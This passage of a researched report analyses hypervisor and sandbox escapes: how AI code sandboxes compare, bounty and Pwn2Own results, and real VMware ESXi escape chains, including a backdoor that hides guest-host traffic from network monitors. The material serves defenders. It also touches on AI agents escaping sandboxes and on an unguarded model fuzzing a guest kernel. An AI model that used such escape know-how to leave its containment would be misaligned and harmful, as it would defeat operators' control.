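The last group can still do harm, because 27 of its flaws could reveal data or read beyond a buffer. The 32 in the first group are the most dangerous. Pan and colleagues built working exploits for all 15 flaws of this type that they tried, 13 in QEMU and two in VirtualBox. They do not show that the other flaws in the group would be as easy to exploit, but their success is a reason to treat a flaw that can change a pointer as a possible escape even if nobody has published an exploit for it.

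### Five sandboxes compared on six measures

Counts of flaws are only one way to compare products. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) examined five products for running code written by AI agents. Three of them use microVMs: arrakis (built on Cloud Hypervisor), e2b (built on Firecracker) and microsandbox (built on libkrun). The fourth, gVisor, handles a program's system calls in its own substitute kernel. The fifth, daytona, uses ordinary containers, which it starts with a program called runc. The study considered a single operator running untrusted code on its own machines, so it left out side channels and attacks between customers.

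| Measurement | What the researchers did | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Attack surface | Tested whether sandboxed code could reach 14 features that past exploits had used | 5 reachable in gVisor, 7 in e2b, 11 in microsandbox and daytona, 12 in arrakis |
| Information leakage | Ran 28 tests for details of the host, such as disk serial numbers | No leaks in e2b or microsandbox, 1 in arrakis, 2 in gVisor, 10 in daytona |
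| Added defences | Checked whether operators could apply seven Linux restrictions | daytona's code ruled out five, gVisor's one, the others' none |
| Flaw history | Counted CVE entries over two years | 11 in the underlying programs |
| Patch speed | Compared release dates with the version each product installs | Some products up to date, others more than a year behind |
| Fuzzing | Looked for public evidence of regular testing | Continuous for gVisor only |

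Of the 11 flaws, four were in runc, three in gVisor, two in Firecracker, two in Cloud Hypervisor and none in libkrun. Andronchik and Lokhmakov classed all four runc flaws, both Firecracker flaws and one Cloud Hypervisor flaw as actual or potential escapes. Nobody had shown that either Firecracker flaw gave an attacker full control of a host.

Over the same two years, the Linux kernel had about 3,500 CVE entries. Andronchik and Lokhmakov reasoned that a flaw in the host's kernel would let code escape a microVM only if the program running the microVM also had a flaw. PwnEscape, published five months later, was a counterexample, and a count of Firecracker's own flaws would not have included it.

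How quickly users get a fix depends heavily on the product built around the hypervisor. The developers of runc, Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor nearly always released a fix on the day they announced the flaw. This means they kept the flaw secret until the fix was ready, but it doesn't show how quickly they wrote the fix. Arrakis, however, had used the same version of Cloud Hypervisor for 471 days, missing 12 newer releases, two of which fixed serious flaws. The self-hosted version of e2b had not updated Firecracker for 399 days and had lacked the fix for one flaw for at least 44 days. Outsiders could not tell which version of Firecracker e2b's cloud service used.

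Andronchik and Lokhmakov chose not to combine the six measurements into a ranking. The type of isolation favors arrakis, which uses microVMs, over daytona, which uses containers. But arrakis was far behind on patches, while daytona received a current version of runc through Docker, the container software it relies on. The default settings of arrakis also gave guests nested virtualization, the feature Januscape and Zapscape used to reach the host kernel.

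### Why a higher count may not mean a weaker product

The number of published flaws depends partly on how hard people have searched. Libkrun had no CVE entries, but Andronchik and Lokhmakov also found no public fuzzing or academic study of it, so they treated its record as unmeasured and left it out of that comparison. A product with more published flaws may have more people testing it. The amount of testing is also hard to judge, because a company may fuzz its own product thoroughly without saying so.

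Vendors of closed products also publish less. Perez-Botero and colleagues excluded VMware because its CVE entries came from outsiders' observations and mostly concerned remote management software. In an open project, anyone can compare two versions of the code and see what changed. A cloud provider that finds a flaw in its private hypervisor can fix it on its own hosts. Its customers have nothing to install and may never hear of the flaw.

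Severity labels do not correct for these differences, because they are inconsistent themselves. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that one flaw in Cloud Hypervisor had a score of 7.2 in one official database and 9.1 in another. The entries differed only on whether an attacker could exploit the flaw over a network. Organisations also disagree about what counts as a security flaw. Of the 43 CVE numbers that Schumilo and colleagues obtained for bugs they found with Hyper-Cube, 12 were for failed assertions, which Red Hat does not regard as security problems.

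Developers may also fix a flaw without saying that it affects security. Four flaws in gVisor received CVE numbers between 165 and 458 days after a release had fixed them. Operators who always ran the latest version already had the fixes, but those who installed only updates labelled as security fixes could have remained exposed for more than a year. During that time, the flaws would have been missing from a count of CVE entries. The kernel's figures can also change later. When Andronchik and Lokhmakov repeated their count for May 2025 after six weeks, it had risen from 28 to 86 because the database was still adding entries.

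### How many flaws are present at once

The number of flaws remaining in a product depends on how many enter each year and how long each survives, and it cannot be determined from a count of discovered flaws alone. If four exploitable flaws enter each year and each survives for three years before the operator installs a fix, the product contains about twelve at any time (4 × 3).

This assumes that both figures stay the same for long enough to reach a balance, so that as many flaws leave each year as enter, and that the fixes add no new flaws. The figures are invented, although four a year is not far from what Pan and colleagues found for QEMU, where five or six flaws a year could change a pointer. Suppose also that, of the three years, 33 months pass before the developers release a fix and three more before the operator installs it. Faster discovery and faster patching then have very different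 effects:

| Change | Flaws without a fix | Flaws with a fix not yet installed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 1 | 12 |
| Developers find and fix flaws in half the time | 5.5 | 1 | 6.5 |
| The operator installs fixes within a week | 11 | 0.1 | 11.1 |
| Both | 5.5 | 0.1 | 5.6 |

Prompt patching hardly changes the total number of flaws, but it removes the ones that are easiest to attack, because a published fix shows an attacker where to look. An operator who stops updating does not accumulate more flaws, because no new code arrives. But after 15 months, about as long as arrakis went without a new version of Cloud Hypervisor, fixes would be public for about six of the twelve flaws on that operator's hosts.

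Lifetimes can also vary widely around the three-year average. Suppose that of the four flaws that enter each year, three last for four months and one lasts for eleven years, about as long as VENOM did. The average is still three years. Three-quarters of the flaws that developers fix each year would be short-lived, but eleven of the twelve flaws present at any time would be long-lived. Under these assumptions, searching old code would reduce the total much more than reviewing new code more carefully.

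Faster discovery would also make the published record look worse for a while. If developers halved the time they take to find a flaw within a single year, they would clear five or six old flaws on top of the usual four. The number of published flaws would rise to about ten that year, even as the product became safer. This safety gain depends on defenders finding the flaws first, and attackers can use the same fuzzers and the AI tools that now speed up such searches.

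## Prize contests and bounties

Prize contests and bounties provide some information about how hard people tried to break a product and which attempts failed, which counts of published flaws do not show. An organiser names a product, publishes the rules and the reward in advance, and checks that an attack works before paying for it. Some organisers also list failed attempts, which papers and advisories rarely include.

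The Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and reports them to the products' makers, runs the best-known contest, Pwn2Own. Entrants attack a product on stage within a set time. *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (Childs, 2026) gives the outcome of every entry on the last day of the May contest, and Childs also reported every outcome from the first two days. Of the 49 entries, 36 worked on stage, eight failed, and entrants withdrew the other five. Ten of the 36 used at least one flaw that somebody had already reported or used, which the organisers call a collision.

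About four in five of the attempted attacks succeeded. People generally enter because they already have an exploit that works on their own machines, so this figure mostly measures how often such an exploit also works in front of judges, not the chance that an attacker who picks one of these products will break it. The contest can show that an attack exists and roughly how reliable it is, but not how many people looked for one and gave up beforehand.

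### From Workstation to ESXi

The first virtual machine escapes at Pwn2Own came in March 2017, when two Chinese teams broke out of VMware Workstation. A team from Qihoo 360 started with a web page opened in Microsoft's Edge browser inside the guest. It used one flaw to take over the browser, a second to take over the guest's Windows kernel and a third, in Workstation, to reach the host. A team from Tencent started with an ordinary program in the guest and used one flaw in Windows and two in Workstation.

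In 2018, at another contest, GeekPwn in Shanghai, the Chinese security company Chaitin demonstrated an escape from ESXi, a hypervisor that companies use on servers. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues explained the attack the following year in *Breaking Turtles All the Way Down* and called it the first public escape from ESXi. They noted that the winners at Pwn2Own had not disclosed how their attacks on Workstation worked. When a method stays secret, the demonstration still proves that an escape is possible, and the maker can repair the flaw, but developers of other hypervisors cannot check whether they have made the same mistake.

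The attack combined the two uninitialised-memory flaws with a mistake in ESXi's security rules. Both memory flaws were in the virtual network card that VMware recommends, so most ESXi guests probably had it. In the first, the card's code set eight bytes of a reply but sent the guest 16. The other eight were left over from earlier work in the host process and could reveal where that process's code was in memory. In the second, the guest supplied an invalid address, and the function that should have prepared a record for it stopped early. The calling code released the record anyway, so the host process freed memory at an address taken from leftover data.

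Zhao and colleagues used these flaws to run code in the host process that emulates the guest's devices. On Workstation, that would have been enough to start other programs on the host. ESXi confines that process, so the attackers also needed the mistake in the confinement rules to get out. Their exploit adapted to the installed version of ESXi and survived a restart of the host.

Pwn2Own offered $150,000 for an ESXi escape in 2019, but nobody won a prize for one until the Berlin contest in May 2025. Nguyen Hoang Thach of the Singapore company STARLabs escaped ESXi there with a single integer overflow, the same kind of arithmetic error that Kortchinsky had exploited in Cloudburst. Childs (2025), in *Pwn2Own Berlin 2025*, reported that the contest awarded $1,078,750 for 28 zero-days. STARLabs finished first with $320,000.

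In 2026, two entries targeted hypervisors, both against ESXi on the third day. Nguyen Hoang Thach won again with one memory-corruption flaw. This time the attack also qualified for an extra award, "Cross-tenant Code Execution", which, judging by its name, means running code in another customer's virtual machine. Giuseppe Calì of Summoning Team could not get an exploit working in the time allowed. The table gives the first wins against each product and every hypervisor entry from 2026.

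| Contest | Entrant | Target | Flaws used | Prize | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Qihoo 360 | Workstation | 3, one of them in Workstation | $105,000 | Escape, starting from a web page |
| 2017 | Tencent | Workstation | 3, two of them in Workstation | $100,000 | Escape, starting from a program in the guest |
| 2025 | Nguyen Hoang Thach | ESXi | 1 | $150,000 | Escape |
| 2026 | Nguyen Hoang Thach | ESXi | 1 | $200,000 | Escape, with the cross-tenant award |
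| 2026 | Giuseppe Calì | ESXi | Not public | None | Failed |

The 2017 chains include the work of taking over the guest, which an attacker who already controls the guest's kernel can skip, so the falling number of flaws does not show that escapes have become easier. The two ESXi wins do show that one flaw can be enough against a product with a good reputation. But the same person achieved both, so they are better evidence of what one very skilled specialist can do than of what attackers in general can do.

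Outsiders cannot tell from the published result why Calì's attempt failed, so the failure adds very little to the case that ESXi is secure. The flaw may have been real but the exploit unreliable, a recent update may have changed something the exploit depended on, or the attack may never have been able to work.

Collisions could in principle give a better idea of how many flaws remain. If independent teams keep bringing the same flaws, they have probably found most of those that people with their skills can find, whereas if their flaws never overlap, many more are likely to remain. This reasoning might work for the AI coding tools at Berlin in 2026, which attracted many entries and several collisions, but not for hypervisors, because only one entry against a hypervisor succeeded.

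### Standing offers from Google and Microsoft

Contests last a few days, but some companies pay for escapes all year. Google opened kvmCTF in June 2024 for flaws in KVM. According to Google's *Virtual Escape; Real Reward* (2024), an entrant books time on a physical machine that runs a single guest, logs in to the guest and attacks the host. A successful attack yields a "flag", a piece of data that serves as proof. The entrant must use a zero-day in KVM itself. Entrants give Google the details only after the kernel's developers have released a patch, so that Google learns them no earlier than anyone else.

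The prices correspond closely to the different degrees of failure that a guest can cause. Google had first announced the programme in October 2023 with much lower ones, which SecurityWeek reported at the time:

| What the attacker achieves | Announced in 2023 | At the opening in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Full escape | $99,999 | $250,000 |
| Writing to host memory at any address | $34,999 | $100,000 |
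| Reading host memory at any address | $24,999 | $50,000 |
| Writing only at a limited distance from some starting point | – | $50,000 |
| Crashing the host | $14,999 | $20,000 |
| Reading only at a limited distance from some starting point | – | $10,000 |

For the lesser results, entrants can choose a host with a debugging tool that detects improper memory use, and an alarm from the tool counts as proof. They can therefore earn something for a flaw without spending weeks turning it into a reliable exploit. Someone who can write to any memory address has usually done much of the work of an escape, but completing the escape raises the reward from $100,000 to $250,000. Google is paying for the demonstration as well as the flaw, although the developers might need the same patch in either case.

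Dark Reading's *Google opens 250K bug bounty contest for VM hypervisor* reports that the contest also excludes flaws in QEMU and rewards only the first successful submission. A team may therefore work for months and get nothing because another team submitted first. Google had received no submissions when the article appeared.

The best-known award is for Januscape, a flaw Kim submitted to kvmCTF. Google paid $250,000 for it, according to the headline of Ars Technica's *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes* (2026). Published accounts had differed on whether the flaw allowed a full escape. Google's rules reserve $250,000 for a full escape, so the payment is good evidence that Kim showed one to Google's judges, at least on the machine Google had provided.

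Yibelo says the pwn.ai team had also researched the same shadow-page code in KVM for kvmCTF before finding PwnEscape. PwnEscape's flaw was in the kernel's networking code, so it would not have qualified for the prize, even if a researcher had used it to break the isolation completely and run code as root on Google's test host.

In 2017, Microsoft began paying up to $250,000 for Hyper-V flaws that let a guest attack the host, with smaller sums for less serious results. Microsoft reported that the largest award from any of its bounty programmes in the year to June 2021 was $200,000, for Hyper-V. The award is stronger evidence of a serious flaw than a CVE entry, because Microsoft had reason to examine the report carefully before paying. But it doesn't give outsiders the details they would need to judge how an attack would have worked.

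### Vercel's two weeks

Unlike Google, which provided a test machine for kvmCTF, Vercel invited people to attack the service its customers were using. It offered up to $1 million in total for reports submitted between 18 August and 1 September 2026. Rewards started at $1,000 for the least serious flaws and went up to $50,000 per report for a flaw that let an attacker read or change another customer's data (Vercel, 2026).

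Vercel runs a customer's program in a container, which is itself inside a Firecracker microVM. The company does not treat the container as a security boundary and offered nothing for getting from it to the guest's kernel. It assumed instead that the attacker already controlled that kernel, and defined two targets outside it:

| Target | What counted as success |
|---|---|
| Compute boundary | Reaching the host from the microVM, or reading, changing, running code in or crashing another customer's sandbox |
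| Network boundary | Contacting a forbidden destination, sending data out, or obtaining passwords and keys that the firewall was meant to keep from the program |

The firewall runs on the host, where the program cannot switch it off. It checks each outgoing connection against the customer's list of permitted destinations. It can also add login details to a request after it leaves the microVM, so the program never holds them. Someone who gets past the firewall has broken containment without escaping from the virtual machine. Vercel defined two targets, which made it possible to tell the two failures apart in the results.

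Vercel wanted a live demonstration and would not pay for problems found only by reading code. It paid once for each underlying mistake, however many ways it could be exploited. Guillermo Rauch, Vercel's chief executive, said in The Stack's *Vercel puts 1m on the table for hackers to escape its sandbox* that the challenge should also show what leading AI models "can and cannot do" against real defences. The chief technology officer had already tried an open-weight model without safeguards. The model mapped the guest's kernel and wrote a fuzzer but did not escape.

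Vercel's final tally for the challenge had one critical finding, PwnEscape. Yibelo writes that Vercel called it the most important report of the programme, and that the same team separately reported a network escape. The team had so reached both targets, but only PwnEscape was an escape from a virtual machine.

Rauch confirmed the finding on 3 October and called it a "KVM 0day", a loose description of a flaw in the networking code. Firerun's *Vercel Confirms a KVM Zero-Day Found by Its Sandbox Bounty* (2026) repeats another outlet's report that the reward was $50,000. If so, Vercel paid the maximum for a flaw that could have exposed customers' data, although nobody had shown that it did. A single critical reward would have used at most 5% of the million dollars. According to The Hacker News, Vercel wrote in its report on the results that a flaw in this layer of the kernel endangered shared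 infrastructure generally.

An earlier Vercel challenge had a very different result. It asked researchers to get past a filter that blocks malicious requests to websites, including attempts to exploit React2Shell, a serious flaw in widely used web software. In *Our million dollar hacker challenge for React2Shell*, Vercel counts 38 valid reports and 20 distinct ways past the filter, for which it paid $1 million. The average of $50,000 for each method equals the maximum reward for the sandbox.

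The difference between 20 successful methods and one critical finding suggests that the sandbox was much harder to break than the filter. But far more people know how to attack a website than a hypervisor, and they can try thousands of variations of a web request in an afternoon. Two weeks is also a short time to attack a hypervisor. Wilhelm needed several weeks to turn a known flaw in KVM into an exploit, and Yibelo did not publish the takeover of a Firecracker host until November, two months after the challenge closed.

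The network boundary had at least one more weakness. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reported in October that the security startup AIR had found a way to get data past Vercel's filter by exploiting how servers handle digital certificates. If AIR found it independently of the challenge, the participants had missed it during two weeks of paid attempts.

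### What a price measures

The size of a prize partly reflects difficulty. At Berlin in 2026, one flaw in Nvidia's container software earned $50,000, while one flaw in ESXi earned $200,000, presumably because the organisers expected few people to exploit ESXi for a smaller prize. But difficulty is only one factor, so offering $250,000 for an escape from KVM and $200,000 for one from ESXi does not necessarily mean that KVM is harder to escape.

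But a sponsor can change a price even if the product hasn't changed. Google raised its top reward for KVM by a factor of 2.5 in the eight months between announcing kvmCTF and opening it, though KVM had not become 2.5 times harder to attack. Rewards also depend on how much a flaw matters to the sponsor. Google relies on KVM for its own cloud and Android, so a flaw there could cost it far more than the reward.

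The order of entries also affects the prize. In Berlin, the first team to take full control of Windows 11 from an ordinary account earned $30,000, and the fifth earned $7,500. For the same kind of attack on Red Hat's Linux, one entrant received $20,000 for a single flaw on the first day, while Kim received $5,000 for a chain of two flaws in the fourth round two days later. Kim's prize for Januscape, two months after that, was 50 times as large.

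Researchers can also sell escapes to exploit brokers. In 2019 Zerodium, which bought exploits and resold them to governments, offered up to $500,000 for an escape from ESXi or Hyper-V, twice Microsoft's maximum and more than three times Pwn2Own's offer for ESXi. The higher price partly pays for secrecy, because a government can use an exploit only until somebody repairs the flaw, and a contest reports the flaw to the people who will repair it. Researchers who refuse to sell to such buyers may accept much less, so a low sale price does not prove that the flaw was easy to find.

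Winning Pwn2Own also brings points, a title and publicity, and a company that sells security tests may gain more from a famous escape than from the prize. If Yibelo's team did receive $50,000, that was a fifth of Google's price for a full escape from KVM. But the team had shown a leak on the live service, and the payment was much closer to Google's price for a leak in KVM. Google would have paid $10,000 or $50,000 for one, depending on how freely the attacker could choose the address to read.

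When someone collects a prize, a defender learns that at least one person or team could carry out the attack and was willing to give it up for that sum plus whatever reputation came with it. An operator protecting something worth much more than $250,000 should therefore assume that a determined attacker could pay for a comparable escape, unless people with the necessary skill are too rare to hire.

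### Why an unclaimed prize proves little

A prize may go unclaimed because the attack was not worth attempting. Suppose two researchers expect that six months' work on a hypervisor would cost them $150,000 in lost pay and give them a 40% chance of an escape. A $250,000 prize is then worth $100,000 to them on average, less than the pay they would lose, so they will do something else. The chance that another team wins first lowers that value further. An attacker who pays salaries whether or not a project succeeds would spend about $375,000 for each escape ($150,000 ÷ 0.4). These figures are invented, but if real ones are similar, a prize could stay unclaimed for years even though any well-funded group could afford the attack.

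An unclaimed prize can be a misleading sign of safety. Google's KVM contest, kvmCTF, received no early submissions, but when it opened, the flaw behind Januscape had been in the kernel for almost 14 years and the one behind Zapscape for almost four. Similarly, Pwn2Own's ESXi prize went unclaimed from 2019 to 2025, even though Chaitin had already escaped from ESXi in 2018.

Entrants also choose their targets. Only two of the 49 entries at Berlin in 2026 were against a hypervisor, while products such as AI coding tools drew far more. The lack of entries against other hypervisors is not evidence of how they would have fared. Someone who has found an escape may prefer to sell it or keep it for later. Someone with two has a reason to use only one in a contest, because the hypervisor's maker will fix any flaw the judges see. An unclaimed prize would be better evidence of a hypervisor's security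 if the organiser also reported how many capable teams had tried, and for how long.

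## Escapes used in real attacks

Criminals and spies who use an escape have no reason to report it, so outsiders learn about such attacks from software makers, government agencies and the companies that respond to break-ins. These sources often publish little. Journalists also use the word "escape" loosely, for attacks on hypervisors in which nothing crossed from a guest to the host.

An escape in a real attack is confirmed if an organisation with access to the evidence says that attackers used a flaw useful only to someone escaping from a guest. It is probable if the attackers had tools built for an escape, or used a flaw that normally can't be used without one, but nobody has published proof that they escaped. In the remaining attacks, they reached the host or its guests by another route.

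| Attack | Where it started | What it reached | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of three VMware flaws before March 2025 | A guest | The host | Confirmed escape |
| Ransomware campaigns that used one of those flaws | Probably a guest | The host kernel | Probable escape |
| Intrusion at an unnamed company, December 2025 | A guest | Probably the host kernel | Probable escape |
| Crisis malware, 2012 | The host | The guests' disk files | Another route |
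| UNC3886, a spying group, reported in 2022 and 2023 | A management server | The hosts, then their guests | Another route |
| Attacks on an ESXi network service in 2020, and ESXiArgs ransomware in 2023 | The network | The host | Another route |
| Attacks on VMware's vCenter, 2026 | The network | A management server | Another route |

The confirmed and probable cases all involve VMware's ESXi and the same three flaws.

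### What the three flaws allowed

On an ESXi host, each virtual machine has its own device emulator, called the VMX process. ESXi confines this process, so an attacker who breaks into it must still escape it to reach the rest of the host.

In Broadcom's *VMSA-2025-0004* (2025), published on 4 March, the company, which owns VMware, announced patches for three flaws that together cover this whole path:

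| Flaw | Where it was | What the attacker needed | What the attacker gained | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-22226 | HGFS, VMware's file-sharing code | Administrator rights in the guest | Contents of the VMX process's memory | 7.1 |
| CVE-2025-22224 | VMCI, a direct channel between guest and host | Administrator rights in the guest | Running code in the VMX process | 9.3 |
| CVE-2025-22225 | ESXi | Control of the VMX process | Writing to the host kernel's memory | 8.2 |

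HGFS handles dragging files between guest and host, as well as shared folders, the feature behind the escapes of 2007 and 2008. Its new flaw was that the code read past the end of a block of memory, which let the guest obtain the extra contents. A leak like this can reveal the randomized addresses that the next step of the attack needs.

CVE-2025-22224 resembles the double fetch in KVM. VMware's code checked something and relied on it later, and if that changed in between, the code could write outside the memory meant for it. Broadcom did not say what the code checked. For CVE-2025-22225, it published only the effect, so developers of other hypervisors cannot look for the same mistake in their own code.

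VMware Workstation had the first two flaws in the table but not the third, which an attacker may not need on a product that does not confine the process. MITRE's *TID-208*, an entry in a catalogue of threats to devices, quotes a 2024 VMware advisory on a similar set of flaws, which also distinguishes products that confine the process from those that do not.

### Why this counts as a confirmed escape

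Broadcom wrote that it had "information to suggest" that each of the three flaws had been exploited "in the wild", meaning against real targets. Microsoft's Threat Intelligence Center, which tracks attackers, had reported all three. The advisory describes the flaws separately and does not say that one attacker used them together. The security company Rapid7 (2025) concluded that an attacker could chain them, and quoted VMware's explanation that someone who had taken over a guest "could move into the hypervisor itself".

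The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added the flaws to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities the same day, citing "evidence of active exploitation" (CISA, 2025). According to The Record's *CISA, VMware warn of new vulnerabilities being exploited by hackers*, federal agencies had until 25 March to install the patches, and VMware told customers to treat them as an emergency.

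CISA may have relied on the same information as Broadcom, so its notice is not necessarily an independent finding. GCVE (2025), a public database of flaws, records "Successful Exploitation" of CVE-2025-22225 with 80% confidence, but its source is CISA's catalogue. All three official records may therefore be based on one investigation by Microsoft.

CISA also lists flaws that attackers have only tried to exploit, so a listing alone usually doesn't show that an attack succeeded. But an attacker must already control a VMX process on the host to try to exploit CVE-2025-22225. That attacker almost certainly came from a guest, because someone logged in to the host as an administrator would have no need to break out of a confined process. Running code in the VMX process is already an escape, whether or not the attack on the kernel then worked.

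Neither Broadcom nor Microsoft has said who the attackers were, whom they attacked, when, or how often. The public record establishes little more than that at least one escape happened before March 2025.

In February 2026 CISA changed its entry for CVE-2025-22225 to say that ransomware groups had used it. Help Net Security's *CISA confirms exploitation of VMware ESXi flaw by ransomware attackers* noted that the entries for the other two flaws still listed ransomware use as "Unknown". The groups must have got into a VMX process, most likely through CVE-2025-22224 but possibly through another flaw. CISA named no group or victim, so these escapes are probable but not confirmed.

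### The intrusion of December 2025

The most detailed account of escape tools in a real attack is *The Great VM Escape*, published in January 2026 by Huntress, a company that watches its customers' computers for intruders. It describes a break-in at an unnamed organisation in December 2025. The intruder probably entered through a SonicWall VPN, a device that lets employees connect from outside. The intruder also controlled a domain administrator's account, which has authority over an organisation's whole Windows network.

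With this account, the intruder first logged in to the backup domain controller, one of the servers that check everyone's passwords, and tried to change the administrator's password, but Huntress's security software blocked the change. The intruder then moved to the main domain controller, evidently a guest on an ESXi host, and started the escape tools there. About 20 minutes later, the intruder cut that server off from the internet but left its connections to the internal network open, and began packing up files to steal. Huntress later stopped the attack, which it thought could have ended in ransomware.

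The tools first check which build of ESXi the host is running. They contain a table of 155 builds, from ESXi 5.1 to 8.0, with 17 memory positions for each. If the host's build is missing from the table, the attack fails. Otherwise the tools leak memory from the VMX process, take over the process, break into the host kernel and leave a backdoor on the host.

The backdoor exchanges messages with guests through a channel inside the host instead of the network, so firewalls and network monitors cannot inspect the messages. Kortchinsky had done something similar in Cloudburst, using video memory shared by the guest and host. The tools then undo most of their visible changes, so that the guest works normally and the host's configuration file looks untouched.

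Much of what Huntress concluded about the tools is inference, and it stated how sure it was:

| Conclusion | Basis | Huntress's wording |
|---|---|---|
| The intruder entered through the VPN | The name of the intruder's computer and the methods used | "high confidence" |
| The tools exploit the three flaws of March 2025 | They use the same parts of VMware's software, in an order that fits | "moderate confidence" |
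| The tools existed more than a year before the patches | Dates in folder names left in the files | "potentially" |
| The developers worked in a Chinese-speaking region | Simplified Chinese in a folder name, and the level of skill | "likely" |
| The developers meant to sell or share the tools | Instructions in English alongside the Chinese folder name | "may suggest" |

The exploit's age matters because it shows how long someone may have been able to escape from fully patched hosts. The program that talks to the backdoor has a folder name containing the date 2 November 2023. This program includes no exploit, but its folder belongs to a project with "vm_escape" in its name. The exploit's folder name contains the date 19 February 2024, just over a year before the patches, and Chinese words that Huntress translates as "All version escape - delivery".

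However, developers can keep working in a folder long after they name it. The same path mentions ESXi 8.0 Update 3, which VMware released in June 2024, so the developers probably finished this version of the exploit later than February. If they finished it soon after that release, they had a zero-day for about eight months. They may have completed parts of it even later, but the 2023 project name suggests that they were already working on an escape through VMCI well before anyone reported the flaw.

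Huntress writes that the intruder gained full control of the hypervisor. Its published evidence covers the tools and the activity on Windows machines but includes no records from the ESXi host. Huntress also does not say whether the host had the patches, which had been available for nine months. The intruder ran tools clearly made for escaping a virtual machine, so the escape probably succeeded, but the published evidence does not confirm it.

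More than 30,000 ESXi servers reachable from the internet may still have lacked the fix for CVE-2025-22224 on 8 January 2026, according to Shadowserver Foundation figures cited by SecurityWeek. The foundation scans the internet for insecure systems, so its count omits hosts on private networks, which an intruder could attack just as well from inside one of their guests.

### Crisis and UNC3886: from the host to the guest

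In August 2012 the antivirus company Symantec reported that a spying program called Crisis could spread into virtual machines. On a Windows computer it had already infected, Crisis looked for the files that hold the disks of VMware guests, opened them and copied itself inside. Although a virtual machine protects the host from the guest, an ordinary one gives the guest no protection from the host, so Crisis needed no flaw in VMware's software. A guest's disk is an ordinary file on the host, and a program that controls the host can change it.

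In September 2022, the security company Mandiant, now part of Google, announced that UNC3886, a group it suspects of spying for China, had installed backdoors on ESXi hosts. The backdoors could run commands on the hosts and in their guests, which is the result people fear from an escape. The group didn't need an escape to install the backdoors, because it already had administrator rights on the hosts.

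Google Cloud later published Mandiant's explanation of how the group got those rights. The attackers took over a server running vCenter, VMware's program for managing many hosts. They recovered the login details that vCenter uses for its hosts and ran a script that listed every host and its guests. They also had a zero-day in VMware Tools, CVE-2023-20867, which let them run commands in a guest from its host without the guest's password. This flaw broke a security boundary, but in the opposite direction from an escape.

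### Ransomware and the management network

Ransomware groups attack hypervisors because encrypting the files on one host can disable dozens of servers at once. They rarely need to start from a guest. In November 2020 the security researcher Kevin Beaumont, then at Microsoft, warned that attackers were trying to exploit a service that ESXi hosts use to find one another on a network. VMware's first patch, in October, had not fully fixed the vulnerability, and a second followed on 4 November, according to Rapid7's *VMware ESXi OpenSLP Remote Code Execution Vulnerability (CVE-2020-3992 and CVE-2019-5544)* (2020). An organisation was at risk if it lacked the second patch and let computers outside its management network reach the service.

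ESXiArgs, a wave of ransomware attacks in February 2023, probably used a related flaw in the same service. VMware had released a patch for that flaw two years earlier. US officials counted more than 3,800 affected servers worldwide. Some victims said they had turned the service off, so the attackers may have had a second way in. Either way, they reached the host's management software over the internet, so the attacks would have worked even on hosts running no guests.

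Taking over a Windows network can also be enough to give attackers control of the virtual machine hosts connected to it. In July 2024 Microsoft reported that ESXi hosts connected to a Windows network gave full control to every member of a user group with a particular name, without checking who had created the group. Several ransomware gangs that had already taken over their victims' Windows networks used this to take over the hosts.

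Attackers were still using such routes in late 2026. Kovacs (2026), in *Newly Patched VMware vCenter Flaw Exploited as Zero-Day by Chinese APT*, reported that Google had linked attacks on vCenter to a Chinese espionage group, which used CVE-2026-123890 to get past the login. Markovic (2026), in *VMware vCenter zero-day exploited for months before patch (CVE-2026-123890)*, identified the group as Armory Castle, formerly UNC5221. According to Security NEXT's *悪用確認済みの脆弱性10件を「KEV」に追加* (2026), CISA added a similar flaw in Xen Orchestra, a program for managing Xen hosts, to its catalogue of exploited flaws on 25 November. It could let an attacker skip the login and act as an administrator.

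Someone who controls a management program can usually stop, copy or delete every guest it manages, which may harm the guests' owner as much as an escape would. But such attacks are evidence about passwords, network design and login code, not about whether a guest can escape.

### No known victims of the 2026 flaws

As of early December 2026, the advisories and news reports on Januscape, PwnEscape and the year's other main flaws describe no confirmed escape against a real victim. The Hacker News noted in October that PwnEscape was not in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities.

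Researchers crossed the virtual machine boundary on commercial services. PwnEscape leaked host memory at Vercel, and CVE-2026-99312 exposed far more of it at DigitalOcean. Oren Yomtov of Terra Security found the second flaw, which affects AMD hosts with nested virtualization. When a reset signal stopped an inner guest, KVM failed to switch the processor back to the outer guest's address table. The processor kept using memory that the kernel had already freed, and once the kernel reused that memory, the outer guest could fill it with a false table. According to The Hacker News, a 2022 patch for another security flaw introduced the mistake.

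Yomtov reported the flaw through DigitalOcean's bounty programme, and the team tested writing to host memory only on its own server. This was an escape on a working cloud but not an attack on its customers. VirtFusion, which makes software for hosting companies, knew of no use of the flaw outside research. No exploit code was public by 20 November, but there was also no public guidance on detecting past attempts, so operators would have had difficulty telling whether someone had already used the flaw.

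Arghire (2026), in *VMware Updates Patch Critical ESX, vCenter Vulnerabilities*, reported on 24 November that some of VMware's newest flaws could let an attacker run code on ESX hosts. ThreatRoundup's *Another vCenter Auth Bypass* (2026) counted 23 flaws in that release and reported no known attacks using them. A few days without reported attacks is very weak evidence that no one is exploiting the flaws. Attackers began exploiting the earlier vCenter flaw in September, about two months before Broadcom patched it.

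### Escapes cost more than other attacks

The public list may be so short partly because escapes are expensive. Google's $250,000 for Januscape, which Ars Technica reported in July, gives some idea of the price. The tools that Huntress found also took a lot of work. Their developers needed several flaws, a way to hide on the host, and memory positions for 155 builds. They could have automated much of the search for those positions, but they still had to obtain the builds and would have wanted to test the results.

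But cost better explains why there are few developers than why there are few attacks. Once the tools exist, reusing them costs little. The December 2025 intruder entered through a VPN and searched the network with common programs, which does not suggest a team that could have written the exploit itself. The word "delivery" and the English instructions are hints that the tools came from someone else. If they did, the intruder may have paid far less than the tools cost to develop.

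Escapes may also be getting cheaper to develop. The PwnEscape team's use of an AI model shows that AI can help skilled researchers find an escape, but it doesn't show that ransomware groups already use AI this way.

### Attackers often have an easier way in

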